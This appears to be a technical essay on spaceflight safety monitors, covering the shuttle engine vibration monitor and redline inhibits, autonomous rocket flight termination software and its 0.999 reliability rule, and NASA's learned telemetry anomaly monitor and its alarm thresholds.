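For most of the shuttle's career, the redlines did not cover vibration in the turbopumps, although vibration can be an early sign that a pump is failing. Engineers could not reliably tell a bad pump from a bad sensor. Davidson and Stephens report in *Advanced Health Management System for the Space Shuttle Main Engine* that an earlier vibration monitor had worked well in ground tests. But on flight STS-32R, several vibration sensors produced noise at once. If the monitor had been active, it would have treated the noise as a failing pump and shut down a healthy engine. NASA postponed its use in flight indefinitely.

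The older monitor checked a pump's total vibration over a range of frequencies. The Advanced Health Management System instead isolated the vibration at the frequency of the pump's rotation, which is about 583 cycles per second at 35,000 revolutions per minute. A damaged or unbalanced rotor shakes the pump once per turn, so much of the extra vibration appears at that frequency, while noise from a faulty sensor usually spreads over many frequencies.

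Each pump had three vibration sensors, called accelerometers. The system worked in four steps:

1. It separated the vibration at the rotation frequency from the rest of each sensor's signal.
2. It tested whether each sensor was believable, for instance by comparing that vibration with the background noise and comparing the sensors with one another.
3. It disqualified any sensor that failed these tests.
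4. It shut the engine down only if all three sensors, or both of the remaining two, exceeded the limit.

The system switched off its own redline when only one good sensor was left, so it could not repeat the STS-51-F error of letting a single remaining sensor stop an engine. With the invented failure rates used earlier, the chance of a false shutdown falls from about 1 in 48,000 to about 1 in 32 million, again only if failures are independent. In return, the pump loses its vibration protection on about 1 launch in 3,400. The noise on STS-32R affected several sensors together, which is a reason to distrust the estimated chance of a false shutdown.

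The new system had served as an active shutdown system on NASA's engine test stands since October 1996. By the time Davidson and Stephens wrote, it had monitored more than 400 tests without a false shutdown. This is good evidence, but a system that falsely shut down an engine in 1 of every 130 firings would still have about a 5% chance of such a record. At that rate, a three-engine launch would have about a 1 in 45 chance of losing a healthy engine. The older monitor had also shown that ground tests could not fully substitute for flight.

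Davidson and Stephens, who were engineers on the project, estimate that the system reduced the risk from the three engines during launch by about 23%. This figure was predicted using a 1998 risk model rather than measured. Flight experience could hardly have tested it, because real failures were so rare. In 113 shuttle missions, no engine had failed catastrophically, and the only in-flight shutdown was the false one on STS-51-F.

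NASA gave the new system authority in stages. A prototype flew on STS-96 in 1999. The system was still passive in December 2006, when Discovery flew STS-116. SpaceNews reported that for Atlantis's STS-117 mission in June 2007, the upgraded computer could shut down an engine for excessive vibration.

While the system could only monitor the engines and not shut them down, NASA also restricted how flight controllers used its data. Controllers could label an engine "suspect", which might affect the choice of abort, but NASA's console procedures forbade them to do so on the basis of vibration data until the shuttle programme had approved the system for redline use. Without this rule, data from an unproven monitor could have influenced the flight through the controllers' decisions.

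### When people should be able to switch the protection off

The redline switch mattered only if an engine's readings went past a limit. Suppose that this happens, and let *r* be the chance that the fault is real. Let *F* be the chance of losing the crew if a failing engine keeps running, and *S* the chance of losing them if the engine shuts down. If a healthy engine would simply carry on, then inhibiting the redlines is safer when:

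*r* × *F* < *S*

If *F* is 80% and the shuttle can reach a runway after the shutdown, *S* might be 5%, and inhibiting makes sense only if the chance of a real fault is below about 6%. If the shuttle cannot reach a runway, *S* might be 50%, and inhibiting makes sense if the chance of a real fault is below about 63%. These figures are invented, but they show why Howard could sensibly turn the redlines on at seven minutes and then, little more than a minute later, turn them off because the sensors had become less trustworthy and a shutdown more dangerous.

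NASA's later procedures similarly weighed the risk of an engine exploding against the risk of an abort with two engines out. They also covered real faults. If an engine was leaking helium and shutting it down would mean losing the shuttle, controllers would inhibit the redlines and let the engine run past the limit. Engineers had set each redline with some margin before catastrophic failure, and the crew could use that margin when the alternative was worse.

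With the redlines inhibited, the engine computer still compared the readings with the limits. A violation turned on a red light in the cockpit and sent a message to Houston, but it no longer shut the engine down automatically. The crew could still shut it down by hand.

People are a slow replacement for automatic shutdown. The newsletter described the team as gambling that a trained person could react as fast as a computer if engine 3 really overheated. That seems too optimistic, because a fuel pump turns more than 500 times a second and Howard's call had to pass through two other people before it reached the crew. In a fast failure, nobody would have pressed the button in time. The better defence of Howard's decision is that running the engine without protection was less dangerous than losing it.

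People may also misjudge whether the fault is real, because failed sensors and a real engine problem can look much the same from the console. With the redlines inhibited, every sensor might report a violation and then drop out. According to NASA's procedures, the situation is probably fine if only the sensors have failed, but the engine is "extremely sick" if the problem is real.

Under the flight rules from May 1988, which appear in the National Academies' *Proposed Weather Factors Governing Launch Commit Criteria and Flight Rules*, controllers would in some cases turn the redlines back on after an engine failure, as soon as the shuttle could reach a suitable runway with one engine. If the runway had two working radio landing aids, this applied even in weather that might leave the crew with no visibility. NASA judged such a landing less risky than continuing with the redlines inhibited.

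Using the switch to turn off this protection could also give the crew another urgent task. According to the *Contingency Abort Training Manual*, if a second engine failed with the switch in AUTO or INHIBIT, the shuttle's main computers would not recognise the failure. The crew had to identify the dead engine and press its shutdown button quickly, or they might lose control of the vehicle.

These objections are strong reasons to limit when and for how long people may use such a switch, but they do not show that the shuttle should have gone without one. A redline that nobody could inhibit would have left Challenger's second engine dependent on a single sensor of a type that had already failed three times that day. Better sensors and voting would have made the switch less necessary, as would a gentler response than shutdown. Davidson and Stephens describe a planned second phase of their system,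 in which another computer could recommend reducing an engine's thrust or adjusting its fuel mixture, and people could still inhibit those recommendations.

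## Flight termination without a range safety officer

On the shuttle, a monitor could shut down an engine, and the crew could switch that monitor off. Some rockets now carry a monitor that can destroy the whole vehicle. If a rocket strays towards people, explosive charges split its propellant tanks and stop its engines, so the wreckage falls on water or empty land. Engineers call this flight termination. For most of the space age, a range safety officer decided when to use it. On many rockets an onboard computer now decides, and on uncrewed flights nobody has to approve its decision.

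### The officer's job

The officer watched a tracking display fed by radar and telemetry. It mapped the rocket's impact point, the place where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. Analysts had drawn limit lines on the map before launch. If the impact point crossed a line, the officer radioed one command to arm the charges and another to fire them. In January 1986, after Challenger broke up, an officer destroyed its two boosters, which were still flying.

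Analysts had to draw the lines well short of any town, because an officer could not act instantly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States, and its *Flight Abort Rule Development* lists delays in the hardware, software, communications and the officer's decision. If the impact point is moving at 5 km a second and three seconds pass between the first sign of trouble and the explosion, the impact point moves 15 km, so the line has to lie at least 15 km outside the area it protects. A faster decision lets analysts move the line closer to that area, which makes a rocket that is only slightly off course less likely to cross it.

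### How the unit on board decides

NASA's Kennedy Space Center and Wallops Flight Facility developed an early autonomous system. Simpson's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* describes it as a self-contained unit with redundant processors that get the rocket's position and motion from redundant satellite-navigation receivers and inertial sensors. Range safety officials still set the rules the system applies. In April 2006 NASA flew the system on a small research rocket in New Mexico, with two navigation receivers and two independently programmed processors. Each processor had its own set of rules, and NASA wrote one set so that a normal flight would trigger nothing.

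Later units use a government program called the Core Autonomous Safety Software. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) describes a system built on it as the only one the US Space Force had approved. The software has three parts: a core that evaluates the rules, a "wrapper" that connects the core to a particular unit's hardware, and a file called the mission data load that holds the rules for one flight.

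Cherry and Russett, in *Core Autonomous Safety Software (CASS) Operational Release (OR) Comparison*, set out how the core works. Both are engineers with the Space Force at Vandenberg in California. In each cycle, the second version of the program goes through roughly these steps:

1. It takes the latest position and velocity from each tracking sensor.
2. It calculates an impact point separately for each sensor.
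3. It applies the rules to each sensor's results. A rule might test whether the impact point has left a permitted area on the map, whether it has crossed a line called a gate, or whether the acceleration is too low.
4. It combines the answers by a vote.
5. If the vote for destruction lasts long enough, it arms the charges and then fires them.

A rule produces no vote when its data are invalid, and three valid votes make a quorum. The people who write the mission data load must decide before each flight what happens with fewer than three. If only two votes remain, they can require both to be for destruction or accept either one. If one remains, they can let it determine the outcome or set the outcome beforehand. On STS-51-F, a single remaining temperature sensor could trigger an engine shutdown, but the shuttle's later vibration monitor did not allow a shutdown based on only one sensor.

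The delay in the last step works like a counter that rises in each cycle when the vote favours destruction and falls in each cycle when it does not. Suppose the program runs ten times a second and needs a count of five to arm the charges and ten to fire them. Three cycles of bad data would not arm the charges, but if the vehicle really left its course, the program would fire them after one second.

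The program can also disable the charges once the rocket no longer needs them. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes NASA software that does the same task and can hold the countdown as well. The software's designers based its types of rule on what human officers already did, and a fairly small set of types could reproduce a wide variety of range practice. This made the software easier to judge, because an officer could read a rule and say whether it was right.

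### When people are on board

For an uncrewed rocket, the safest response to an internal fault is often to destroy the vehicle, since a false alarm costs money but a missed detection could kill people on the ground. With a crew aboard, a false alarm can kill too. NASA (2023) warned in a technical bulletin that companies were adapting units designed for uncrewed rockets to crewed ones. Those units were well protected against failing to fire but lacked the usual protection against firing by mistake. An accidental explosion would give the crew's escape system no chance to work.

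Adding a second termination unit reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose each unit has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to fire when it should, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing when it should not. If either unit can destroy the rocket and failures are independent, the chance that both fail to fire drops to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a false firing doubles to about 1 in 5,000. Requiring both units to agree would nearly eliminate false firings but raise the chance of a missed firing to about 1 in 50.

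NASA builds protection against false firing into each unit. Engineers place several electrical barriers, called inhibits, between the power supply and the charges, and monitor them so that one cannot fail unnoticed. They also arm the circuit only when firing is imminent. The Space Force's ranges required similar precautions while workers were near the rocket, but allowed operators to leave the arming switch in ground equipment and did not require them to monitor the firing inhibits in flight. The ranges were concerned with protecting the public and the ground crew, who were not threatened by an accidental explosion in flight.

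NASA's bulletins differ on how much protection a crew needs. The 2023 bulletin calls for a design in which no two failures can fire the charges, while the 2024 bulletin calls for tolerance of a single failure. If each barrier had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing independently, a third barrier would reduce the risk from one in a million to one in a billion. But adding barriers would not protect against a software error that opened them all at once, so NASA also wants something independent to monitor the software.

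On a crewed flight, the unit must also delay destruction until the capsule is clear, a need that NASA lists as specific to crewed rockets. The delay uses up some of the time saved by removing the officer. If the capsule needs three seconds, the impact point in the earlier example again travels 15 km, and the analysts have to move their lines back out.

NASA also expects designers to consider what people should be able to see, command and override during launch. One option is for the unit to monitor the flight and advise people, leaving the decision to them. Slides published by the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA, 2019) list advising the crew as a possible use of the autonomous system on crewed flights.

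### The requirement of 0.999

Section 450.145 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires a highly reliable flight safety system to have "a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence". The figure applies separately to the part on the rocket and to any part on the ground, so a system that needs both could meet the rule with an overall reliability of only about 0.998. An autonomous unit can avoid this second allowance for failure by working without a ground part. According to FAA (2026), the set of rules that includes this section has governed all US commercial launch licensing since March 2026.

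It is easy to work out how much testing would prove such a figure directly. If a system works with probability *R* on each independent trial, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability *R*ⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least *R* with confidence *C*, testers need a run of successes so long that a system with a reliability of only *R* would achieve it with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, and therefore *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*)

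For *R* = 0.999 and *C* = 0.95, this gives −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2, so testers need 2,995 trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the number to about 4,740.

| Reliability to prove, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |
| 0.99999 | 299,572 |

The rule requires a *design* reliability, supported by suitable design, analysis and testing, so a company does not have to destroy 2,995 rockets to comply. An earlier version of the requirement, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), used the same numbers but was more explicit. Applicants had to analyse every possible single point of failure and calculate a predicted reliability from a valid statistical model.

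Redundancy makes the calculation manageable for hardware. Suppose either of two identical units can terminate the flight. The pair reaches 0.999 if each unit reaches about 0.968, because the chance that both fail is then 0.032 × 0.032, or about 0.001. Showing 0.968 at 95% confidence takes only 94 trials without a failure. This calculation assumes that the units fail independently, which is reasonable for a cracked solder joint, much less reasonable for vibration that shakes both units, and plainly wrong for two copies of the same program.

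### Why testing cannot prove very high software reliability

For the most critical software on airliners, engineers often aim for a far stricter target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, the same reasoning gives about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

Testing many computers at once does not help enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, engineers testing 10,000 copies would wait about 114 years on average to see a single failure.

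Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, also examined two ways around this. One is to measure how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate. In an experiment they cite, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended the trends for this program and five others to the point where each would be reliable enough. Just finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

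The other idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions fail independently, each once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a program. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. For very reliable programs, a longer test would not show whether the versions fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, engineers could run three versions for 100 years, probably see no shared failure, and still overestimate the system's safety by a factor of about 300.

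So NASA's use of independently programmed processors in 2006 was a sensible precaution, but nobody could put a reliable number on its benefit.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what an observer should believe about a system if the only evidence is that it has run for some time without failing. Under one simple assumption about the observer's initial ignorance, the chance that it will survive the same length of time again is only about 50%. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has about an even chance of surviving the next thousand, and its record is very little evidence about the next million. Littlewood again concluded in a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that only relatively modest levels of reliability can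 be justified scientifically.

These arguments do not rule out evidence from sources other than testing. In 2012, Littlewood and Rushby considered such evidence for a system with one complicated channel and a second channel simple enough that it might have no faults. If the complicated channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and reviewers can justify being 99% sure that the simple channel has no faults, the chance that both fail on a demand is at most about 1 in 100,000. The 99% is hard to justify and has to come from proof and review. The argument also covers only failures to act, and a second channel that can trigger termination could still do so by mistake.

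### Why 0.999 is still hard to show

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is a million times easier to demonstrate than 1 in a billion. A computer might simulate 2,995 stray rockets in a day. Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing can work for a system that rarely receives new inputs. By their figures, if each test takes a tenth of a second, proving a one-in-a-billion target would take over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives a single input a month.

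The decision to destroy a rocket is needed at most once per flight, so it seems closer to the monthly input. Simulation is therefore much better evidence here than it would be for an airliner's flight controls. But the 2,995 trials count as statistical proof only if the simulated failures resemble real ones in kind and frequency, and engineers can simulate only failures they have thought of.

False firing is a harder problem, because the unit could fire by mistake in any cycle of any flight. Suppose NASA allowed one false destruction in 100,000 crewed launches, a small part of the roughly 1 in 270 risk it accepts for a mission. Showing through flights alone that the unit met this limit would take nearly 300,000 launches without a false firing.

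Software tests also don't cover what happens after the command. When SpaceX's Starship went out of control on its first full test flight in April 2023, the autonomous system issued its command and the charges exploded. The software apparently made the right decision, but the rocket stayed in one piece for around 40 seconds longer, so people on the ground did not get the protection they were meant to have. Months later, *Termination shock* (O'Callaghan, 2023) noted that no official public account explained exactly how the system should have worked and what had gone wrong.

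### The evidence that regulators accept instead

Since regulators cannot get statistical proof, they combine weaker kinds of evidence. For hardware, the rules require tests of the design and of each finished unit, and further tests before flight. Operators must also measure conditions in flight to check that the tests were severe enough. For software in general, FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021) bases the developer's obligations on how critical each item is. Numerical evidence plays a smaller part. FAA guidance on proving the reliability of termination systems allowed to meet a lower standard does not cover their software (Federal Register, 2025).

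The core program is small, with 13,460 lines of code in its first version, and its rules are fixed before launch. An engineer can trace a command to destroy the rocket back to the rule that caused it and work out by hand whether the rule applied. Before flight, the program checks that the mission data load is correctly formatted and uncorrupted. These checks would not catch a boundary an analyst had drawn in the wrong place. Starliner's sequencers failed in much the same way in 2019, following correct instructions from a wrong starting time.

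Although the core is small, Cherry and Russett list two known errors in the version that the government certified in July 2015. If a rocket's impact point crosses the 180° meridian, the program can give a longitude outside the normal range, and some rules may then evaluate the impact point incorrectly. If a rule uses the same lookup table more than once, only the first result is reliable. Cherry and Russett also describe the method for moving gates as vulnerable, and the next version dropped it.

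Operators can avoid the table error by giving the program duplicate tables. They can also ask for corrected code, but they must then certify it again themselves. This gives them a strong incentive to leave a known error in place and write the rules around it, which may even be safer for a program with a long record. The Space Force certified updated releases of its second and third versions in May and June 2026. Cherry and Russett recommend the third, which corrects the errors and can allow for air resistance when it calculates the impact point. But at 28,632 lines, it is more than twice as long as the first, so there is more code to review and less of it has a flight record.

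Independent reviewers are another safeguard, though companies complain that there are too many. The SpARC, a committee that advises the FAA on its launch rules, objects to duplicate reviews of the standards for termination systems. Staff at the federal launch ranges already adapt these standards to each rocket, and the FAA accepts the result as meeting the 0.999 requirement. The FAA then reviews the changes as well, sometimes with conflicting comments. The committee wants it to leave the changes to the ranges unless a range departs materially from the agreed process. It also proposes to exempt termination systems from the FAA's separate review of computing systems.

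The complaint about delay is fair, and two offices reading the same document may not find twice as many errors as one. But the committee largely represents the companies that bear the cost of review. Since testing cannot settle whether the software is right, dropping the second review would be unwise without first checking how often it has found something that the range missed.

### How the range changed

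NASA and the Space Force introduced the autonomous system slowly. According to Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, the team behind NASA's unit expected development to take one year, but it took four and included hundreds of mandatory tests and several test flights. Even 500 successful, realistic tests of the whole unit would have supported a reliability of only 99.4% at 95% confidence, so the case for 99.9% also depended on analysis and independent verification.

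SpaceX first flew its autonomous termination system in shadow operation, while officers still had the power to destroy the rocket. Evidence from shadow flights builds up slowly, even on false alarms. Thirty flights without a false alarm would show only that the false-alarm rate was probably below about 10% per launch. In February 2017, a Falcon 9 made the first launch from Florida's Eastern Range with the onboard system in charge. The federal ranges later decided to require autonomous termination from 2025.

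The new system removed the officer's real-time decision and much of the equipment that supported it. For flight termination, ranges no longer need distant radar and command stations or the specialists who ran them, and companies can launch from places that never had them. The operator must still keep people out of the danger area, check the weather, confirm that critical systems are ready, and record the rocket's position and velocity during flight. Safety-critical staff must have proper training and rest.

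Analysts now make some of the officer's judgements in the weeks before launch, when they draw the boundaries and write the voting rules. They have more time than the officer had and can test a rule on thousands of simulated flights, but they cannot see what the rocket is actually doing. If they fail to foresee a situation, the unit will apply a rule written for a different one. The shuttle controller Jenny Howard could recognise a pattern of failing sensors during the flight and change her mind about the redlines, but nobody can do the same for the unit on an uncrewed rocket.

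### Why this evidence transfers poorly to learned software

Flight termination is an unusually good task for a monitor with authority to act. Physics largely determines where a rocket will fall, and people agree before launch on where it must not fall, so a simulator can be used to check whether the monitor's decisions are right. There is no equally clear standard for a monitor that learns what normal telemetry looks like. When it reports that a pump is behaving oddly, engineers may need days to decide whether anything is wrong.

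A learned monitor also lacks rules that an officer could read and approve, so the case for it depends more heavily on tests.

Retraining can change almost every number in a neural network, so strictly speaking, a monitor with 2,995 successful trials would have to start again from zero after being retrained. When programmers correct one rule in a conventional program, they can often show which other parts the change affects and keep some of the earlier evidence. Engineers also could not safely multiply the failure rates of several networks trained on the same records to estimate the chance that all of them fail together, because a fault missing from the records could cause them all to fail.

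An advisory monitor does not need a reliability of 0.999, but even a modest claim takes a long time to prove in service. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of faults, engineers would need to see it catch 59 real faults in a row. The hypothetical spacecraft system described earlier has two faults a year, so this would take about 30 years. A monitor that catches exactly 95% of faults would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of catching all 59.

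## A learned monitor on the space station consoles

By October 2007, NASA was running a learned monitor, the Inductive Monitoring System (IMS), in Houston at the console position responsible for keeping the space station pointed the right way. The monitor was advisory and still in shadow operation because NASA had not finished certifying it, its developer, David Iverson of NASA's Ames Research Center, told NASA Tech Briefs. Engineers at Ames had written the first version in 2003 for an experimental rocket engine on a test bed, according to NASA's *Machines That Tell You When They're Sick*.

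### From old telemetry to boxes

The program needs no description of how a system works and no list of possible faults. It needs archived telemetry from a time when the system was healthy. Iverson, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *General Purpose Data-Driven System Monitoring for Space Operations*, describe the method, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers choose a set of related measurements. They can add calculated ones, such as how fast a pressure is changing or the gap between a valve's commanded and actual position.
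2. The program treats all the values from one moment as a single point. Two measurements give a point on a flat graph, and 13 give a point in 13 dimensions. Mathematicians call such a list of values a vector.
3. It puts the measurements on a common scale, usually by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. This is normalisation. Engineers can then give important measurements extra weight.
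4. It works through the old data in order and groups nearby points into boxes, a technique called clustering. Each box has a minimum and a maximum for every measurement. If a new point is close enough to the centre of the nearest box, the program stretches that box to take it in, with a little to spare. Otherwise it starts a new box around the point.
5. During operation, it calculates the distance from each new point to the nearest box. A point inside a box has a distance of zero. The program also reports how far each measurement is outside the box, so that people know where to look first.

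Take an invented wheel with two measurements, motor current and bearing temperature. In the training data, the current averages 2.0 amperes with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the temperature averages 20 °C with a standard deviation of 5. The wheel runs under either a light or a heavy load, and the program builds a box for each:

| Box | Current | Temperature | Current, normalised | Temperature, normalised |
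|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light load | 1.4 to 1.6 A | 14 to 17 °C | −1.2 to −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.6 |
| Heavy load | 2.4 to 2.6 A | 23 to 26 °C | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.2 |

A reading of 1.75 A and 19 °C becomes −0.5 and −0.2. The nearer box is the light-load one, and the reading exceeds its upper limits by 0.3 in current and 0.4 in temperature. The distance is therefore √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, with temperature contributing slightly more.

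A reading of 1.5 A and 24 °C would pass limit checks of 1 to 3 A and 10 to 30 °C, and both values are common in the training data. But the bearing is as warm as it gets under a heavy load, while the motor is drawing only a light-load current. On the common scale, the reading is at −1.0 for current and 0.8 for temperature, which is 1.4 from the light-load box and 1.8 from the heavy-load box. The program reports the smaller distance, 1.4, all of which comes from temperature.

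The monitor's sensitivity depends on the size of the boxes. A single box holding all the training data would run from 1.4 to 2.6 A and from 14 to 26 °C. The odd reading would fall inside it and score zero, and the monitor would amount to a pair of limit checks. Smaller boxes make the monitor more sensitive, but they also leave gaps where healthy readings can fall if the training data did not include them.

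A switch measurement, such as a valve indicator that can only read open or closed, jumps across its whole scale whenever it changes. At the usual weight, that jump would outweigh changes in all the other measurements. Spirkovska, Iverson and colleagues, in *Anomaly Detection for Next-Generation Space Launch Ground Operations*, recommend leaving such measurements out or, failing that, giving them about a ten-thousandth of the usual weight.

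### Gyroscopes and cooling loops

The station turns without using propellant by tilting four large spinning wheels, called control moment gyroscopes. Some had worn enough to malfunction and need replacing, so the attitude controllers wanted early warning of the next failure. They and the developers chose nine telemetry measurements and four calculated ones, including vibration, bearing temperature, wheel speed and electric current. For each gyroscope, the developers took seven to ten months of archived data at one reading a second, or roughly 18 to 26 million points. They built a separate model for each gyroscope because the four behave differently.

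Four copies of the program then ran on the console, one for each gyroscope. Every second, each copy measured how far the latest telemetry was from its model. The console plotted this distance over time and alerted the controller if it grew large.

NASA next made a general version, the Anomaly Monitoring Inductive Software System (AMISS), that controllers could run on any station console with any set of measurements. One early use was monitoring the external cooling system, in which two independent loops of liquid ammonia carry heat to radiators outside the station. The developers used a year of data to model the pumps, tanks and radiators. They also modelled each loop as a whole, since some faults show up only in how the parts affect one another.

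AMISS passed its acceptance tests in 2009, along with 15 monitoring applications for the cooling system and the rate gyros, which measure how fast the station is turning. Iverson and colleagues say the cooling system monitor was certified in June and had supported controllers continuously since its installation. Schwabacher, Martin and colleagues report in *Ares I-X Ground Diagnostic Prototype* that NASA certified the software as Class C. Class C is two classes below the software of a human-rated spacecraft.

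As Iverson described it in 2007, certification checked that the code did what people expected with various inputs and ran properly on mission control's computers. Controllers did much of the evaluation themselves, and no one had to show what share of faults the monitor would catch. This seems a reasonable standard for an advisory monitor, because if it missed a fault, controllers still had their limit checks and could watch the data themselves, as long as they did not start to neglect either.

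The controllers' requests are the best sign that they found the tool useful. The developers had run AMISS on archived data from a backup rate gyro, and it detected signs of decline in data from several months before the unit went out of service. NASA announced at the time that the attitude controllers then asked for their own rate gyro monitor. According to NASA, a flight controller also demonstrated the cooling monitor to Boeing's thermal engineers in the Mission Evaluation Room, and they asked for the software.

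Spirkovska and colleagues had chosen IMS for launch operations partly because its method is easy to understand, which made mission controllers more likely to trust it. A controller can read the edges of a box in amperes and degrees, whereas a neural network's coefficients are much harder to relate to the equipment. In Lee and See's terms, people can base their trust on the system's process while there is still little record of its performance.

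### Faults found in old recordings

The rate gyro fault was one of several that IMS found after the fact. It detected precursors in archived data from one of the station's control moment gyroscopes, dating from nearly 15 hours before the gyroscope failed. It also flagged anomalies in the 2003 launch data from Columbia's damaged wing, although conventional monitoring had shown no values out of limits.

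Such results show that the telemetry contained a warning and that the program could extract it. They are much weaker evidence of how the program would perform on an ordinary night shift, because the researchers already knew which unit had failed and roughly when. To judge the warning, a controller would need to know how often the distance rose by as much when nothing was wrong, and the accounts of these successes don't include that figure. At one check a second, even one false alarm per million checks would mean about 32 a year for each gyroscope.

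A test on two hydrogen leaks is more informative because the researchers deliberately made it harder. In March 2009, hydrogen leaked from a connection while workers were filling the shuttle's external tank for mission STS-119, and NASA called off the launch. Spirkovska and colleagues trained IMS on the later, successful filling for the same mission, then ran it on the data from the leak. With seven measurements, including the leak detectors, the distance closely followed the leak. They then removed the leak detectors and a valve indicator, leaving two pressures and two temperatures. The program still flagged the leak, though a little later and less strongly. The same model gave similar results on a second leak, before STS-127 that July. The program thus caught real faults from indirect signs, but there were only two, both in the same place.

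The developers also report using IMS live in 2011, when NASA tested a mock-up of a deep-space habitat in the Arizona desert. IMS had been trained on a small amount of data from practice runs there. Within the first day, it detected a failure in the data network that the operators had not noticed until they were told of the result. No lives depended on the habitat, but in this case the fault was not known beforehand.

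### Choosing the alarm threshold

Someone has to decide how large a distance must be before the console alerts anyone. If the training data covered every healthy condition, any distance above zero would justify an alert, but no archive is that complete.

Engineers usually set the threshold by a rule of thumb. They run the model on healthy data kept out of training, then set the threshold at, say, three standard deviations above the mean score. If the scores followed a bell curve, healthy readings would exceed this threshold about 0.135% of the time, or about 117 false alarms a day at one check a second. But the scores may not follow a bell curve, and Iverson and colleagues warn that the right threshold can change drastically from one data set to the next. To reduce false alarms, engineers can raise the threshold or use a filter that issues an alert only after several bad readings in a row.

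The more rigorous method uses the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which radar engineers developed. It plots the share of faults detected against the rate of false alarms, for every possible threshold. Suppose a monitor gives five healthy moments scores of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two faulty moments scores of 0.5 and 0.9:

| Threshold | Faulty moments detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
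| 0.05 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.7 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 5 |

Engineers can pick the row that suits them. They can also compare whole monitors by the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty moment scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The faulty moment scores higher in nine of the ten possible pairs here, so the area is 0.9. The area would be 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for guessing.

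Nobody can fill in the middle column without examples of faults, and NASA has hardly any because it maintains its equipment so well. People use the rule of thumb because it needs only data from healthy equipment, but they can't use it to estimate missed detections.

NASA later developed an add-on, the Meta Monitoring System, to help people interpret the distances. According to Tech Briefs (2022), it learns how often each score occurs in normal operation and during anomalies, then compares the two. If a run of scores occurs in 2% of normal periods and 20% of anomalous ones, it is ten times as likely during an anomaly as during normal operation. But anomalies are so rare that most such runs may still come from a healthy system. The add-on also needs recorded anomalies to learn how often scores occur during them, so the shortage of such records limits it too.

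### Simulated faults for Ares I-X

In October 2009, NASA launched Ares I-X, an uncrewed test of a rocket meant to carry astronauts in the Orion capsule. During the preparations, a team tried IMS on the first stage's steering system and the ground hydraulic equipment that served it. The rocket was new, so it had no earlier flight data for training. But its first stage came from the shuttle's solid-fuel booster, and the steering hardware was nearly identical, so the team trained IMS on data from seven shuttle flights.

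The shuttle's steering system had very rarely failed, so the team had to invent failures and insert them into healthy shuttle data to draw an ROC curve. Martin, Schwabacher and Matthews describe four of these failures in *Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Performance for the Ares I-X Ground Diagnostic Prototype*: a leak of hydrazine fuel, an overheating hydraulic pump, a leak of hydraulic fluid, and a stuck actuator, the device that moves the engine nozzle.

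For most of these, the team simply made a reading rise or fall in a straight line. For the fuel leak, they also worked out the physics. Nitrogen gas pushes on the hydrazine in a spherical tank. As the liquid escapes, the gas expands into the space it leaves and its pressure falls, which slows the leak. While liquid remains above the hole, the pressure is approximately:

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ × (1 + *t*/*τ*)^(−2/3)

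Here *p*₀ is the starting pressure and *τ* is a time that depends mainly on the size of the hole and the tank. The pressure falls to 63% of *p*₀ after *τ*, then continues to fall more and more slowly. IMS detected this realistic leak about as well as the straight-line version. This result is mildly reassuring about the crude simulations, but it covers only one kind of failure, which the team had anticipated.

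The team then counted every moment of a simulated fault as a separate example. This gave them plenty of examples, but many came from the same fault. A single ten-minute fault sampled 25 times a second yields 15,000 examples.

The area under the curve was 0.999 on data from the launch pad and 0.869 on data from the assembly building. The lower score was mostly due to the fuel leak, which raised the distance little more than normal activity did, so no threshold could catch every simulated failure without false alarms. The launch pad score may overstate performance, since Martin and colleagues link it to the long quiet periods in the pad data, against which almost any disturbance stands out.

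Alongside IMS, the team ran a conventional program called TEAMS. Engineers had given it a model of 893 ways the equipment could fail, and it worked out which of them fitted the results of a set of tests. The developers had hoped IMS would detect problems sooner. In 21 trials with simulated faults, IMS was earlier than TEAMS in two, later in 13 and tied in six. In two of the fuel-leak trials, IMS took more than three and a half hours, while TEAMS took about two minutes or less.

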